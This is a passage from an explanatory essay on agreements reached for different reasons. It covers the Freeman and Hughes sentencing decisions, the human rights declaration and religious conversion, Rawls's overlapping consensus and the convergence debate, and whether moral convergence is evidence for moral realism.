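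The Ninth Circuit replied with an example from the District of Columbia court. Suppose the prisoner and the prosecutors use one range to settle on a sentence. The judge finds that a different range applies because of the prisoner's criminal record, but accepts the sentence anyway for reasons unrelated to the first range. Sotomayor would let the prisoner ask for a shorter sentence because his agreement used the first range, but the plurality would not, because that range played no part in the judge's decision. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented in *Davis*, thought this misread the plurality, and that its approach would help every prisoner Sotomayor's would. The majority answered that the plurality had said only that such sentences were "likely" to be based on the range.

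If the majority was right, a court that followed Sotomayor in this example would help a prisoner whom eight of the nine justices would have turned away. A court that followed the plurality would face a similar problem in the second kind of case, because it would help a prisoner whom five justices would have turned away.

One rule does match the majority in every row. Under it, prisoners could ask for a shorter sentence only if the agreement used the range and the judge relied on it. Group D judges the goat thieves in the same way, treating an act as wrong only if it both does harm and breaks custom. But no justice in *Freeman* thought that both conditions were necessary, so a lower court that adopted this rule would follow the justices' votes without sharing any justice's reasons.

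### How the Court repaired the split

In the meantime, whether a prisoner could ask for a shorter sentence depended on where he had been tried. Tyrone Davis, sentenced in Washington State to 18 years for crack cocaine offences, could ask because the Ninth Circuit had rejected Sotomayor's test. Erik Hughes, sentenced in the Southeast for drug and gun offences, had agreed to 180 months in prison. The judge calculated a range of 188 to 235 months and called the sentence compatible with the guidelines. Less than two months later, the commission adopted a change that lowered the range to 151 to 188 months. But Hughes's agreement hadn't mentioned any range, so under Sotomayor's test he couldn't ask for a shorter sentence.

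Hughes appealed, and in *Hughes v. United States* (2018) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider both what *Marks* meant and what the sentencing law meant. Six justices answered only the question about sentencing. They held that a sentence is based on the sentencing range if the range was part of the framework the judge relied on in imposing the sentence or accepting the plea deal. Hughes could therefore ask for a shorter sentence, though the trial judge could still refuse. On the same day, the Court ruled against five other prisoners because their judge had set the range aside and relied instead on mandatory minimum sentences and credit for helping the authorities.

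The majority also said that a prisoner is ineligible if the judge didn't rely on the range, whether or not the agreement referred to it. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote both this opinion and the plurality opinion in *Freeman*, so the Ninth Circuit had probably understood him correctly.

The justices left the *Marks* rule as it was. During the hearing, Breyer said that if someone asked him to write something better, he wouldn't "know what to say" (Marceau, 2018, *Justices clarify when prisoners can benefit from sentencing-guidelines changes*).

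Sotomayor joined the majority, although she still thought her own reading of the law was the most convincing. She wrote that her earlier opinion had contributed to confusion in the lower courts, and that she was now voting for clarity and stability. So the six justices in *Hughes* also agreed for different reasons. This time the difference did no damage, because all six endorsed the same test, which a lower court can apply without knowing why each justice accepted it.

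Sunstein recommends agreements in which judges share at least a low-level reason. The justices who agreed in *Freeman* shared only the result, so the case is not a good argument against such agreements. It does show how important the low-level reason is, because the justices couldn't end their split without agreeing on which feature of a plea bargain matters, though they didn't need a common theory of punishment.

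### Rights without a why

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recorded the most famous remark about agreeing for different reasons. According to Angelus News, his 1951 book *Man and the State* describes a meeting about human rights where someone was astonished that advocates of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The advocates replied that they agreed "provided we are not asked why".

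In Maritain's own account, this happened at a meeting held by the French national commission for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. People often retell it as a story about the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Angelus News does so, and the philosopher V. Bradley Lewis has Maritain give the answer himself. The people who agreed at the meeting were not the governments that would have to abide by the declaration.

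In 1947 and 1948, UNESCO asked thinkers in many countries for their views on human rights. Not all of them shared Maritain's view of philosophies as permanently opposed. The Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir replied that the days of separate civilisations with "divergent conceptions of human rights" were over, as quoted in The UNESCO Courier. UNESCO published a selection of the replies in *Human Rights* (1949), with an introduction by Maritain. The editors aimed for a representative sample and included some thinkers who disagreed with UNESCO's conclusions.

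Historians disagree about how much this inquiry mattered. First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights* says that the Declaration's drafters used Maritain's work for UNESCO. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes his formal part in the process as brief. *Letters to the Contrary* examines where the inquiry's reputation came from. Its author heard a political theorist make a striking claim about the inquiry and asked for his sources. The theorist named only Mary Ann Glendon's *A World Made New*, whose main source was the volume that UNESCO itself had published in 1949.

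The inquiry may still have had some influence, but an organisation's own account is weak evidence of its importance. Maritain's remark is best read as describing how such an agreement can work, and we can learn little from it about how the drafters reached theirs.

The Declaration's preamble does offer a kind of reason, which is that recognising the "inherent dignity" and equal rights of all people is the foundation of freedom, justice and peace. A Catholic can take this dignity to come from God, and a secular humanist can trace it to people's ability to choose how to live. Both can agree to this wording, but it may not settle what they should do when their ideas of dignity lead to different conclusions.

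### The freedom to change one's religion

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained: the Soviet Union, five other communist states, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. One of Saudi Arabia's main objections was to Article 18, which protects freedom of religion, including the freedom to change one's religion.

Two people can support freedom of religion for different reasons that don't conflict as long as everyone keeps the faith they were born into. One thinks each person has the right to decide what to believe, and the other thinks people have a duty to worship God that no government should obstruct. Both will condemn a ruler who closes a mosque or a church. But if a Muslim wants to become a Christian, the first will defend her choice, while the second may think she is abandoning the duty that freedom of religion exists to protect.

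Muslims also disagreed with one another about the article in 1948. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended it by appealing to the Qur'an's teaching that people may choose whether to believe, and he pointed out that Islam seeks converts. The Saudi government drew on the same scripture and reached the opposite conclusion. Like Shweder's broad families of moral reasons, the category of "Islamic" reasons is too broad to predict someone's view of conversion.

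Later negotiators softened the wording. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty from 1966, protects the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion and doesn't mention changing it. A government that rejected conversion could read this as a right to keep one's religion, and a government that accepted conversion could read "adopt" as including a new one. In 1993, the committee of experts that monitors the treaty said that the phrase includes the right to replace one religion with another. Like the courts after *Freeman*, the committee had to choose between readings that had been left open, but unlike the Supreme Court, it couldn't make governments accept its choice.

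Political interests probably also played a part. Delegates from several Muslim countries complained that Christian missionaries had prepared the way for foreign interference, which was a reasonable fear for countries with recent experience of colonial rule. The Saudi monarchy based much of its authority on protecting Islam, so a public right to leave the faith threatened that authority as well as its theology. Khan had an interest on the other side, because he belonged to the Ahmadi minority, whom many other Muslims regard as heretics and who would benefit from strong protection for unpopular beliefs.

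A case in which these motives would lead to different responses can help to distinguish them. Suppose that a man leaves Islam after reading on his own, without meeting a missionary. A government worried only about foreign interference should have no objection, and could address its worry by restricting foreign missions. A government that thinks leaving the faith is wrong in itself would still object. Saudi courts have treated apostasy as a crime without asking whether a missionary was involved, which suggests that fear of interference was not the whole reason. But this test can't separate religious conviction from a ruler's interest in appearing devout, because both give him a reason to punish the man. To tell those apart, one would need to see whether the government still enforces the rule when doing so reduces its support at home.

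## Is an agreement more stable with one shared reason or with many separate ones?

A government that respects religious freedom only because it fears its neighbours may stop when the neighbours grow weak. The American philosopher John Rawls wanted to know whether people with different religions and philosophies could keep supporting the same basic laws when the balance of power changed.

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) starts with an unstable kind of agreement, which Rawls calls a *modus vivendi*. His model is a treaty between two hostile states. They choose terms that neither can gain by breaking, and both keep the treaty for that reason. If circumstances change so that one state can gain by breaking the treaty, it may do so. Rawls thinks religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe would have been like this. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had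 a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

In an overlapping consensus, each party supports the same principles of justice for its own moral reasons. Rawls imagines three parties. One has a religion that teaches that faith must be free. Another follows Kant or Mill and values people's autonomy or individuality. The third has no complete moral theory, but thinks that fair cooperation between citizens normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. To test whether this is more than a modus vivendi, Rawls asks whether any party would withdraw its support if its followers came to dominate society. The believer would not, because her religion teaches that faith must be free regardless of which group is strongest.

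Moral grounds alone do not make an agreement last, though. The sixteenth-century Catholic who ended toleration would have done so out of moral duty. Rawls also doubts that utilitarians can reliably belong to the consensus, because restricting some people's freedom might sometimes increase total welfare.

In later work, Rawls called his goal stability "for the right reasons". Thrasher and Vallier explain in *The Fragility of Consensus* (2013) that a conception of justice has this stability when citizens comply with it from moral motives, rather than because it happens to suit them. Stability imposed by police would not meet Rawls's goal.

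In Rawls's account, citizens have separate reasons for accepting the principles, but when they argue about the most basic laws, they are supposed to offer *public reasons*, which draw on political values that all of them can accept. A believer may support toleration because she thinks God wants faith to be free, but in public she should be able to defend it by appealing to the equal freedom of citizens. Rawls thought an agreement on principles was "worthless" unless people also agreed on how to weigh evidence and decide what the principles require.

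### Must citizens share their reasons?

Philosophers in the public reason tradition hold that the state may coerce people only if it can justify its laws to them, but they disagree about which reasons count. Schultz-Bergin (2021) explains in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* that the *consensus* view requires reasons that all reasonable citizens share or at least have access to. The *convergence* view requires only that every citizen have sufficient reason of her own to accept the law.

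Suppose a town is considering a law that would close its shops one day a week. Some people support it because they believe God commanded a day of rest, some because shop workers need time off, and some because they want a quiet street. On the convergence view, the law is permissible if everyone in town has at least one of these reasons. On the consensus view, the religious reason doesn't count, and the law is permissible only if a reason everybody can accept, such as the workers' health, is enough to justify it.

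In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) defends convergence because he thinks it better respects people's liberty and reasonable disagreements. He argues that a rule admitting only shared reasons discriminates against communities of faith and threatens the practice of exempting religious people from some laws. Rawls and several later critics object in various ways that convergence creates problems of information by letting in so many private reasons. Vallier replies that this is a benefit because it makes liberals rely less on deliberation and think more about how to design institutions.

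### The case that consensus is fragile

Justifying a law to citizens does not ensure that they will obey it. Thrasher and Vallier argue that Rawls's consensus is fragile. They start by accepting, as Rawls did, that even people with a sense of justice will act justly only if they expect others to do the same. Otherwise they fear that others will take advantage of them. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin, 2023) represents this problem as a two-person game. The numbers measure how well one of the two people does.

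| | The other person complies | The other person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Don't comply | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other person complies, complying is worth 3*p* on average and not complying is worth 1 + *p*. Complying is therefore better only when *p* is more than a half.

The next premise is that, for Rawls, citizens get this assurance mainly by giving each other public reasons, which show that they accept the shared principles. Thrasher and Vallier don't think that law or observation alone could provide it in his theory. Penalties only make people comply, and someone who sees her neighbour obey can't tell whether he accepts the principles or is giving in to pressure.

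But it is hard to tell from people's arguments what they are committed to. Rawls at first wanted to keep religious and philosophical arguments out of debates about fundamental political questions. He later relaxed this rule twice, and in the end he allowed them as long as people also gave sufficient public reasons "in due course". Suppose someone defends a restriction on abortion in religious language. She may accept the shared principles and have a public reason that she hasn't mentioned yet, or she may reject the principles. Her listeners can't know. Talk is also cheap. In the table, each person does better if the other complies, whatever she plans to do herself, so even someone who intends to break the rules has a motive to sound loyal. (The payoffs that Thrasher and Vallier print lack this feature, because a person who breaks the rules gets 3 either way, but they describe the game as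 having it.)

Their last premise is that mistakes spread. If a few citizens wrongly conclude that others are abandoning the principles, they may stop complying themselves, and people who see this may follow them. In what economists call an *informational cascade*, people ignore their own information and copy what others have done.

Thrasher and Vallier conclude that Rawls's consensus could collapse even if every citizen were sincere and just. They think that consensus is unrealistic in a diverse society, but they object less to how much public reasons demand of people than to Rawls's permissive rule, which lets people say so much that their words give little assurance. A stricter rule would reduce the confusion but restrict free speech, and people would still make mistakes.

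### What the experiments show

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory games. David Sally reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that people generally cooperate more if they can talk first, even when nothing holds them to their promises. This effect became much weaker as the number of interactions grew. Cristina Bicchieri found that people cooperate more if they come to see themselves as a group. In experiments by Rick Wilson and Jane Sell, cooperation fell when players could exchange promises before every round.

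Thrasher and Vallier use financial markets as their example of cascades. David Porter and Vernon Smith set up small markets in which traders kept trading an asset after its underlying value had fallen to zero. These bubbles were especially likely when public information was easy to get but unreliable, and later work found that experienced traders were almost as prone to them.

Thrasher and Vallier admit that most experiments on cheap talk involve small groups with little at stake. Sally's main finding, that talk increased cooperation, also counts against them. The market experiments are a loose analogy, because a trader can profit from other people's mistakes by selling to them before the price collapses, while citizens have no obvious way to do the same. More importantly, none of these experiments, as Thrasher and Vallier describe them, compares people who share a reason with people who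 have separate ones. The experiments are decent evidence that strangers shouldn't rely on talk alone, but they don't show that separate reasons would make an agreement more stable.

### Traffic lights and their limits

Thrasher and Vallier want citizens to get their assurance from public rules instead. At a crossing without lights or signs, drivers have to coordinate with horns and eye contact, which is slow and sometimes fails. With a traffic light, each driver only has to believe that the others will obey it. One may stop at red because he cares about pedestrians and another because she fears a fine, and neither needs to know the other's reason. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, in which people act on a common signal and nobody can do better by ignoring it if the rest follow it. Thrasher and Vallier think courts, statutes and social norms provide such signals for a whole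 society.

Hédoin replies that this solution hardly improves on Rawls's, because it takes for granted the stability it should explain. A court can coordinate people only if they already recognise its authority. Thrasher and Vallier accept that a society must start with some institutions that people see as legitimate, and they compare reform to repairing a ship at sea. Hédoin adds that Rawls could use courts and norms too. He also thinks people must share some ways of reasoning to respond to a signal in the same way. Drivers agree on what a red light means, but the lower courts that had to apply *Freeman* disagreed about what the Supreme Court had told them.

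Hédoin's own defence of Rawls relies on this kind of shared reasoning. If a judge gives a public reason, members of the same political community may all infer that others will comply, and each may know that the others are inferring the same thing. He concedes that this may not work in a very diverse society and does not solve the problem of misunderstood signals. He doubts that convergence alone can produce more than a modus vivendi.

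Fryfogle (2018) argues in *The Fragility of Convergence* that convergence, which Thrasher and Vallier defend, can't maintain assurance either, because of the same deep disagreements that they say undermine Rawls's consensus. For example, a resident who supports the town's shop law because she wants a quiet street may have no idea what would lead her devout neighbours to stop supporting it, since she doesn't know their religion well enough to tell which of its teachings might change.

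Hédoin also reports a proof by Hun Chung that, however few people would break the rules regardless of what others did, one can construct a situation in which the only equilibrium is for everyone to break them. This can happen because a reasonable person needs to know that the other person is reasonable, that the other person knows the same about them, and so on without end. But the proof shows only that a breakdown is possible. If 1% of people always break the rules and everyone else is expected to comply, the chance of meeting someone who complies is 99%, well above the 50% required in the table.

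### Losing a reason or meeting a new case

An agreement can fail because people lose their reason for it, or because their reasons lead to different verdicts on a new case. Separate reasons can help the agreement survive the loss of one of them, while a shared reason can help people agree on a new case.

Imagine two towns, Weston and Easton, that each have a law closing shops on Sundays. Everyone in Weston supports the law only because shop workers need a day off. In Easton, a third of the people support it for the workers' sake, a third because God commanded rest, and a third because they like the quiet.

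Now the national government guarantees every worker two days off a week. Nobody in Weston has a reason to keep the law any more, but in Easton only a third of the people have lost theirs, and the rest can outvote them.

Suppose instead that the government does nothing, but a company opens a self-service shop with no staff. Everyone in Weston agrees that it should be allowed to open on Sundays. In Easton, the people who care about workers agree, but the devout object to any trade on a holy day, and the people who like quiet want to know how many cars it will bring.

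How well separate reasons protect an agreement depends on how many people have to support it. Suppose each of the three reasons independently has a 10% chance of losing its force within a generation. The table gives the chance that the law loses the support it needs.

| Who holds which reasons | The law needs a majority | The law needs everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same single reason | 10% | 10% |
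| Three equal groups, each with its own reason | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Everyone has all three reasons, and any one is enough | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Separate reasons make the law safer if it needs a majority, but much less safe if it needs everyone, because losing any one group's support is then enough to defeat it. This is awkward for the convergence view, which requires every citizen to have sufficient reason to accept a law. Allowing different reasons makes universal acceptance easier to reach but less stable. If a group lost its reason, the law might stay in force, but the state could no longer justify it to that group. Agreement is safest when each person has several reasons, as the bottom row shows.

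The reasons may not be independent either. If online shopping caused most of Easton's shops to close, two of the three reasons would disappear together, because the street would be quieter all week and few shop workers would be left to protect.

People who share a reason can still disagree about some new cases. If a shopkeeper in Weston wants to open on Sundays and serve customers herself, people there may disagree about whether she is one of the workers the law protects. Hédoin describes a similar objection to Rawls, that public reasons may not settle some questions, such as what the European Central Bank's monetary policy should be. On other questions, public reasons may support both sides, so people can choose whichever reason suits their interests.

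### What each author was worried about

Rawls tests whether an agreement would survive a shift in power, which can take away a party's reason for agreeing. A sixteenth-century Protestant who tolerated Catholics because he couldn't defeat them would lose that reason if he became strong enough to win. But the test doesn't cover reasons lost in other ways. Rawls says that an overlapping consensus survives shifts in power "so long as the three views are affirmed and not revised", which leaves out a believer whose church stops teaching that faith must be free.

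Rawls was hopeful about such changes. He thought most people don't work out exactly how their political principles follow from their religion or philosophy, and many come to value the principles for the good they do. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their religious or philosophical views instead of the principles. A modus vivendi could therefore become an overlapping consensus over several generations. People in Easton who first accepted the law only to keep the peace with their devout neighbours might come to enjoy their Sundays and want to keep them. For new cases, Rawls relied on public reasons and shared rules of evidence, though he expected people to keep disagreeing about some questions, such as exactly where to separate church and state.

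Thrasher and Vallier's 2013 paper also considers the loss of a reason, in this case the expectation that other people will comply. Everyone needs this expectation, whatever else they believe. Its failure would affect religious and secular people alike, so a variety of moral reasons protects the agreement less than the table suggests.

Thrasher and Vallier turn to new cases in a later paper, *Political Stability in the Open Society* (2018), where they argue that people will disagree about justice as deeply as they disagree about the good life. Jonathan Quong, who defends the consensus view, thinks disagreements about justice are different because the people involved share enough principles to resolve them, at least in theory. Thrasher and Vallier reply that this is true only of people who are already liberals. They add that even people who accept the same conception of justice will disagree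 about which institutions it requires.

Their solution is to keep the constitution stable and let ordinary laws change. Citizens would have to agree on broad limits and on how to settle disputes, but not on why a particular law is good. In Easton, the council could vote on the shop without staff, and the devout could accept the result while still thinking it wrong. If the town were large enough, each district could decide for itself. This would settle the case without a shared reason, but residents couldn't predict the council's decision from the law they had agreed on.

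Easton could make the decision more predictable by writing into the law that its purpose is to protect shop workers. The devout might accept those words to get their day of rest, just as the justices in *Hughes* accepted one test for different reasons. But the shop without staff could then open on Sundays, which the devout believe is wrong. They would be more likely to accept the wording if they hadn't thought of such a shop.

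## Is agreement reached for different reasons evidence of moral truth?

The people of Easton agreed on their Sunday law for three different reasons, and they might think this makes the law more likely to be right. A detective reasons the same way when a fingerprint, a receipt and a witness all point to one suspect. This reasoning only works for moral verdicts if there are moral truths. It also matters whether the three reasons led to the same law because of its merits or because of something else.

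*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth doesn't depend on what people think or do. If realism is correct, slavery was wrong even in societies where everyone approved of it. Some antirealists believe there are no moral truths, while others think moral truths depend on people's attitudes or way of life.

### Arguments from disagreement and agreement

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie used the variety of moral codes to argue against realism. He thought that people's moral views reflect how they live. They approve of monogamy, for example, because their society practises it, and not because they have perceived that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation is compatible with realism, since people could approve of monogamy out of habit and still be right. To count directly against realism, the argument needs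 a premise about what people could find out. One version is:

1. If there are objective moral truths, people can discover many of them when they are well informed, unbiased and thinking clearly.
2. If so, people in those conditions will mostly agree about morality.
3. People in those conditions disagree about morality a great deal.
4. So there are probably no objective moral truths.

Realists usually reject the third premise. They attribute many disagreements to bias, self-interest or, as Duncker and Asch did, different beliefs about the act. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people have been reasoning about ethics without religion for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement. Enoch concludes in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement in itself has "almost no weight" against realism.

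Agreement can also serve as an argument for realism. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), quotes a version by Enoch, which in simpler words is:

1. In many subjects, people widely agree about the central claims.
2. The best explanation is that these subjects have objective truths, which people's opinions gradually approach.
3. So these subjects have objective truths.

Whether this argument works for ethics depends on its second premise. People who agree that theft is wrong may have recognised a truth, or they may agree for some other reason.

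### What independent sources would add

Suppose three societies each judge moral questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Before asking them about an act, we think it is as likely to be wrong as not. If it is wrong, the chance that all three say so is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If it isn't, the chance that all three call it wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. So if all three condemn the act, the probability that it is wrong is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93.

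When societies reach the same moral verdict for different reasons, the difference can help make their mistakes independent. If three societies relied on the same scripture, one error in it would mislead all of them. But people can give different reasons for a verdict they got from the same source, just as three witnesses may describe a robbery in their own words after reading about it in the same newspaper.

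Every society has to stop its members from stealing from each other, whatever the moral truth about theft. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every society would condemn the act for practical reasons like this, whether or not it is wrong. The table shows how this changes the probability that the act is wrong after a given number of societies have all condemned it.

| Societies that condemn the act | Mistakes are independent | 10% chance that all would condemn it anyway |
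|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.56 |

In the last column, agreement among ten societies is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten independent judges who are each right only 70% of the time would all condemn a wrong act less than 3% of the time, so when all ten condemn an act, practical need is the more likely explanation. But if each society were right 99% of the time, the probability after ten had agreed would be 0.90.

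Nobody knows how reliable societies are on moral questions, because nobody has a set of known correct answers to check them against. If each society were right only half the time, their agreement would be no evidence at all, and if each were right 30% of the time, three societies condemning an act would leave only a 7% chance that the act was wrong. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, so it can't show that realism is true, only how agreement might support a particular verdict if it is.

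People's reasons can also give us grounds to doubt their moral judgment. In Easton, the workers' need for rest and the neighbours' wish for quiet could both be good reasons for the law. But if one society thinks that only harm makes an act wrong and another thinks that only breaking custom does, at least one of them is mistaken about what makes acts wrong. The mistaken society's verdict on theft may still be correct, but only because theft usually both harms someone and breaks custom.

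### Would societies have agreed anyway?

The anthropologist Oliver Curry and his colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages about ethics and norms. They looked for seven kinds of behaviour that help people cooperate, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing things fairly and respecting property. According to Sauer, the records described the behaviour as morally good in 99.9% of cases.

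A group whose members didn't value cooperation would probably have done badly, so we would expect all these societies to value it even if there were no moral truths. People in them may still have recognised that cooperation is good. In *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, Klenk (2021) considers the hypothesis that moral language itself is an adaptation that increases cooperation.

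A belief can be reliable even if it has an evolutionary origin. People evolved to see predators because seeing them was useful, and it was useful only because the predators were there. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, whom Sauer quotes, argues that moral judgment could have grown out of similar practical abilities, such as telling good places to live from bad ones. But condemning theft would help a group cooperate whether or not theft was objectively wrong.

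A realist could reply that theft is wrong because it undermines cooperation that benefits everyone. If so, the pressure that leads societies to condemn theft would also lead them to the truth. But agreement about theft doesn't show that morality is about cooperation, so the realist needs a separate argument for that claim.

Agreement would be better evidence of moral truth in cases where people have little to gain from cooperating. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whom Sauer also discusses, point out that people now give moral standing to severely disabled people and to animals, who may have nothing to offer in return. If societies with little contact all reached this view, the need to cooperate would not easily explain their agreement. But people disagree widely about who deserves moral concern.

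Over roughly the last three centuries, many societies have turned against slavery, torture and discrimination. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognise moral truths. On his account, some people are less biased than their contemporaries and also tend to have more influence, so their views spread.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical evidence fits antirealism better than realism. Nathan Cofnas attributes the trend largely to self-interest, but Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, finds a gap in that explanation. Sauer objects to Huemer that people could reason long before the last three centuries, so reasoning alone doesn't explain why the change came when it did. He prefers Joseph Henrich's theory that the medieval church broke up large kinship groups, after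 which people became more willing to cooperate with strangers.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that a general trend towards agreement isn't enough to defend moral realism without a history of how the agreement came about. That seems right, especially because the societies in question traded with, conquered and copied one another. If twenty countries abolished slavery under each other's influence, their agreement doesn't provide twenty independent pieces of evidence that slavery is wrong.

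### Can agreement count against realism?

Sauer thinks that agreement is a problem for realists. In *The Argument from Agreement* (2019), he turns the usual argument from disagreement around:

1. If there were objective moral truths, we would expect a lot of moral disagreement.
2. There isn't much moral disagreement.
3. So there are no objective moral truths.

Sauer bases the first premise on a comparison with science. Many truths of physics, biology and economics are so counterintuitive that few people without training believe them. If moral truths were equally hard to discover, moral experts should have found some that surprise everyone else. He thinks they have found very few.

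The second premise covers only basic values, since Sauer accepts that people disagree about many other moral questions. Besides Curry's research, he cites Shalom Schwartz's survey of 25,863 adults in 44 countries, which found that people everywhere share ten broad values, including security, tradition, pleasure and concern for others.

A blog post, *the argument from agreement* (2020), objects that realism on its own predicts neither agreement nor disagreement. Realism is only the claim that the truth doesn't depend on what people think, so any prediction needs a further assumption about how easily people can discover the truth. People agree about chairs and apples, for instance, and both are real. Sauer replies to this example that most realists think moral knowledge takes more investigation than knowledge of apples does.

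Perhaps some moral truths are easy and others hard. Sauer answers that people agree on the most basic moral principles, whereas most people don't know the most basic laws of physics. But "pain is bad" is less like relativity than like "dropped stones fall", which physicists and everyone else accept. The moral counterpart of relativity would be a theory that explains why acts are wrong, and philosophers disagree about those theories. Sauer recognises this problem but replies that rival theorists still largely agree on what people ought to do. That agreement on verdicts leaves open how far the theorists agree on principles.

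### Disagreement that verdicts can hide

In an example from Sauer, two people think there should be no difference in average income between two groups. One thinks income should be proportional to intelligence, and happens to believe the groups are equally intelligent. The other doesn't think income should depend on intelligence. Sauer calls their agreement superficial. If they learned that one group was more intelligent on average, they would disagree about whether it should earn more.

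A survey of verdicts alone would count these two people as agreeing, just as a survey about ordinary thefts would miss the difference between groups A and B in the goat village. Surveys that rely on familiar cases therefore undercount disagreement about principles. They can also overcount it, because people who share a principle may disagree about the facts, as with the widow and the fish.

The evidence for universal values has the same weakness. The ethnographic records show that societies value both helping relatives and dividing things fairly, but the 99.9% figure doesn't measure what people think a man should do when he can help his brother only by cheating a stranger. Like the agreement in Sunstein's example that murder is wrong, agreement that both values matter may not settle such a case.

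Sauer sets aside differences in how much importance people give to each value. He mentions the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The Maragoli of Kenya think fairness requires offering about 25%, while Americans think it requires about 45%. Sauer considers this difference small compared with what we can imagine, such as a society that thinks cooperation is wrong. But groups A and B also differ only in emphasis, and they give opposite verdicts on every case that separates harm from custom. If differences in emphasis don't count as fundamental, much of the agreement Sauer finds comes from how he defines agreement.

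The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias have looked for disagreement that better information wouldn't remove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they rely on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute the difference to a culture of honour, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders, who could protect their animals from thieves by having a reputation for violent revenge.

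Northerners and Southerners would presumably both condemn a man who hits a stranger for no reason. They are more likely to disagree if the stranger has just insulted him, so a survey that covered only unprovoked attacks would not reveal the difference. Doris and Plakias argue that this disagreement would probably persist in ideal conditions, because neither ignorance of the facts nor any obvious bias explains it.

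They put this forward tentatively, and Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, disputes their use of such studies. One problem is that the people Cohen and Nisbett studied may never have tried to make their moral beliefs consistent. A Southerner who did so might decide that an insult doesn't justify a punch, or a Northerner might decide that it does. The research doesn't show whether they would then agree.

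Different reasons don't always conflict, either. Ana cares about the son's promise and Tom cares about what the son owes his mother, but both might matter morally, so a realist could say that each has noticed part of the truth. Their reasons conflict only if Ana thinks that a son who never promised has no duty to visit the grave, or Tom thinks that promises don't matter.

### Parfit's mountain

Parfit hoped that the main moral theories were less opposed than they seemed. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. He had three theories in mind, each of which tells people to follow certain principles:

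- His version of Kant's theory selects the principles "whose universal acceptance everyone could will".
- *Contractualism* selects the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- *Rule consequentialism* selects the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and contractualism support the same principles. Roughly, he thought that everyone has good enough reason to will the principles that would make things go best, and that there are no others everyone could will. On his view, somebody would have a stronger objection to any alternative than anyone has to these principles, so nobody could reasonably reject them.

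If Parfit was right, some of the most persistent disagreements among philosophers would not affect what people should do, which would weaken the argument from disagreement. However, there are several reasons to doubt that his three climbers provide independent evidence of the same truth.

Baumann points out in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* that the result depends on which versions of the theories Parfit chose. *Act consequentialism*, which judges each act by its own results, conflicts more sharply with common moral beliefs than rule consequentialism does. Parfit later tried to reconcile act consequentialism with his other theories, but he only partly succeeded and didn't endorse it. He also left out virtue ethics, which focuses on what kind of person one should be. And he regarded his version of Kant's theory as a form of contractualism, so the agreement between those two theories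 is less surprising.

The theories have also influenced each other. Baumann's *Looking Back and Ahead* suggests that decades of argument have brought their verdicts closer together. For example, a critic might object that consequentialism would let a judge convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, and consequentialists could answer by counting the violation of his rights as a bad outcome. W. D. Ross opposed consequentialism, but he could not accept that people must keep a promise however terrible the results, so he allowed other duties to outweigh a promise.

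Many philosophers also use *reflective equilibrium*, a method Parfit approved of, in which they adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. Philosophers who start from similar judgments and give them weight will tend to build theories that agree on those cases. Baumann uses this history to explain how theories with different foundations could give the same verdicts without coincidence. But the same history makes their agreement weaker evidence of truth. Three curves drawn through the same points will meet there even if the points are wrong, and theories fitted to the same judgments can likewise agree because they share the same mistakes.

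### Theories that never disagree

Some philosophers have tried to show that for any plausible moral theory, one can construct a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdict in every possible case. They call this *consequentializing*.

Suppose Ana thinks she must not break a promise even to stop two strangers from breaking theirs. A simple consequentialist who wants as few broken promises as possible would disagree, because one is fewer than two. To match Ana's verdict, the consequentialist can count who breaks a promise as part of the outcome. When judging what Ana should do, each promise she breaks counts as −10 and each promise anyone else breaks counts as −1. Breaking her promise then scores −10 and keeping it scores −2, so keeping it has the better outcome. When judging what someone else should do, that person's own broken promises count as −10 instead.

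These numbers stop matching Ana's verdict if her broken promise would prevent eleven others, because the theory then requires her to break it. To match a rule without exceptions, the theory must rank every outcome in which she breaks a promise below every outcome in which she doesn't. If Ana would also keep a promise today when breaking it would stop her from breaking two next week, the ranking must depend on when she breaks a promise as well as on who breaks it.

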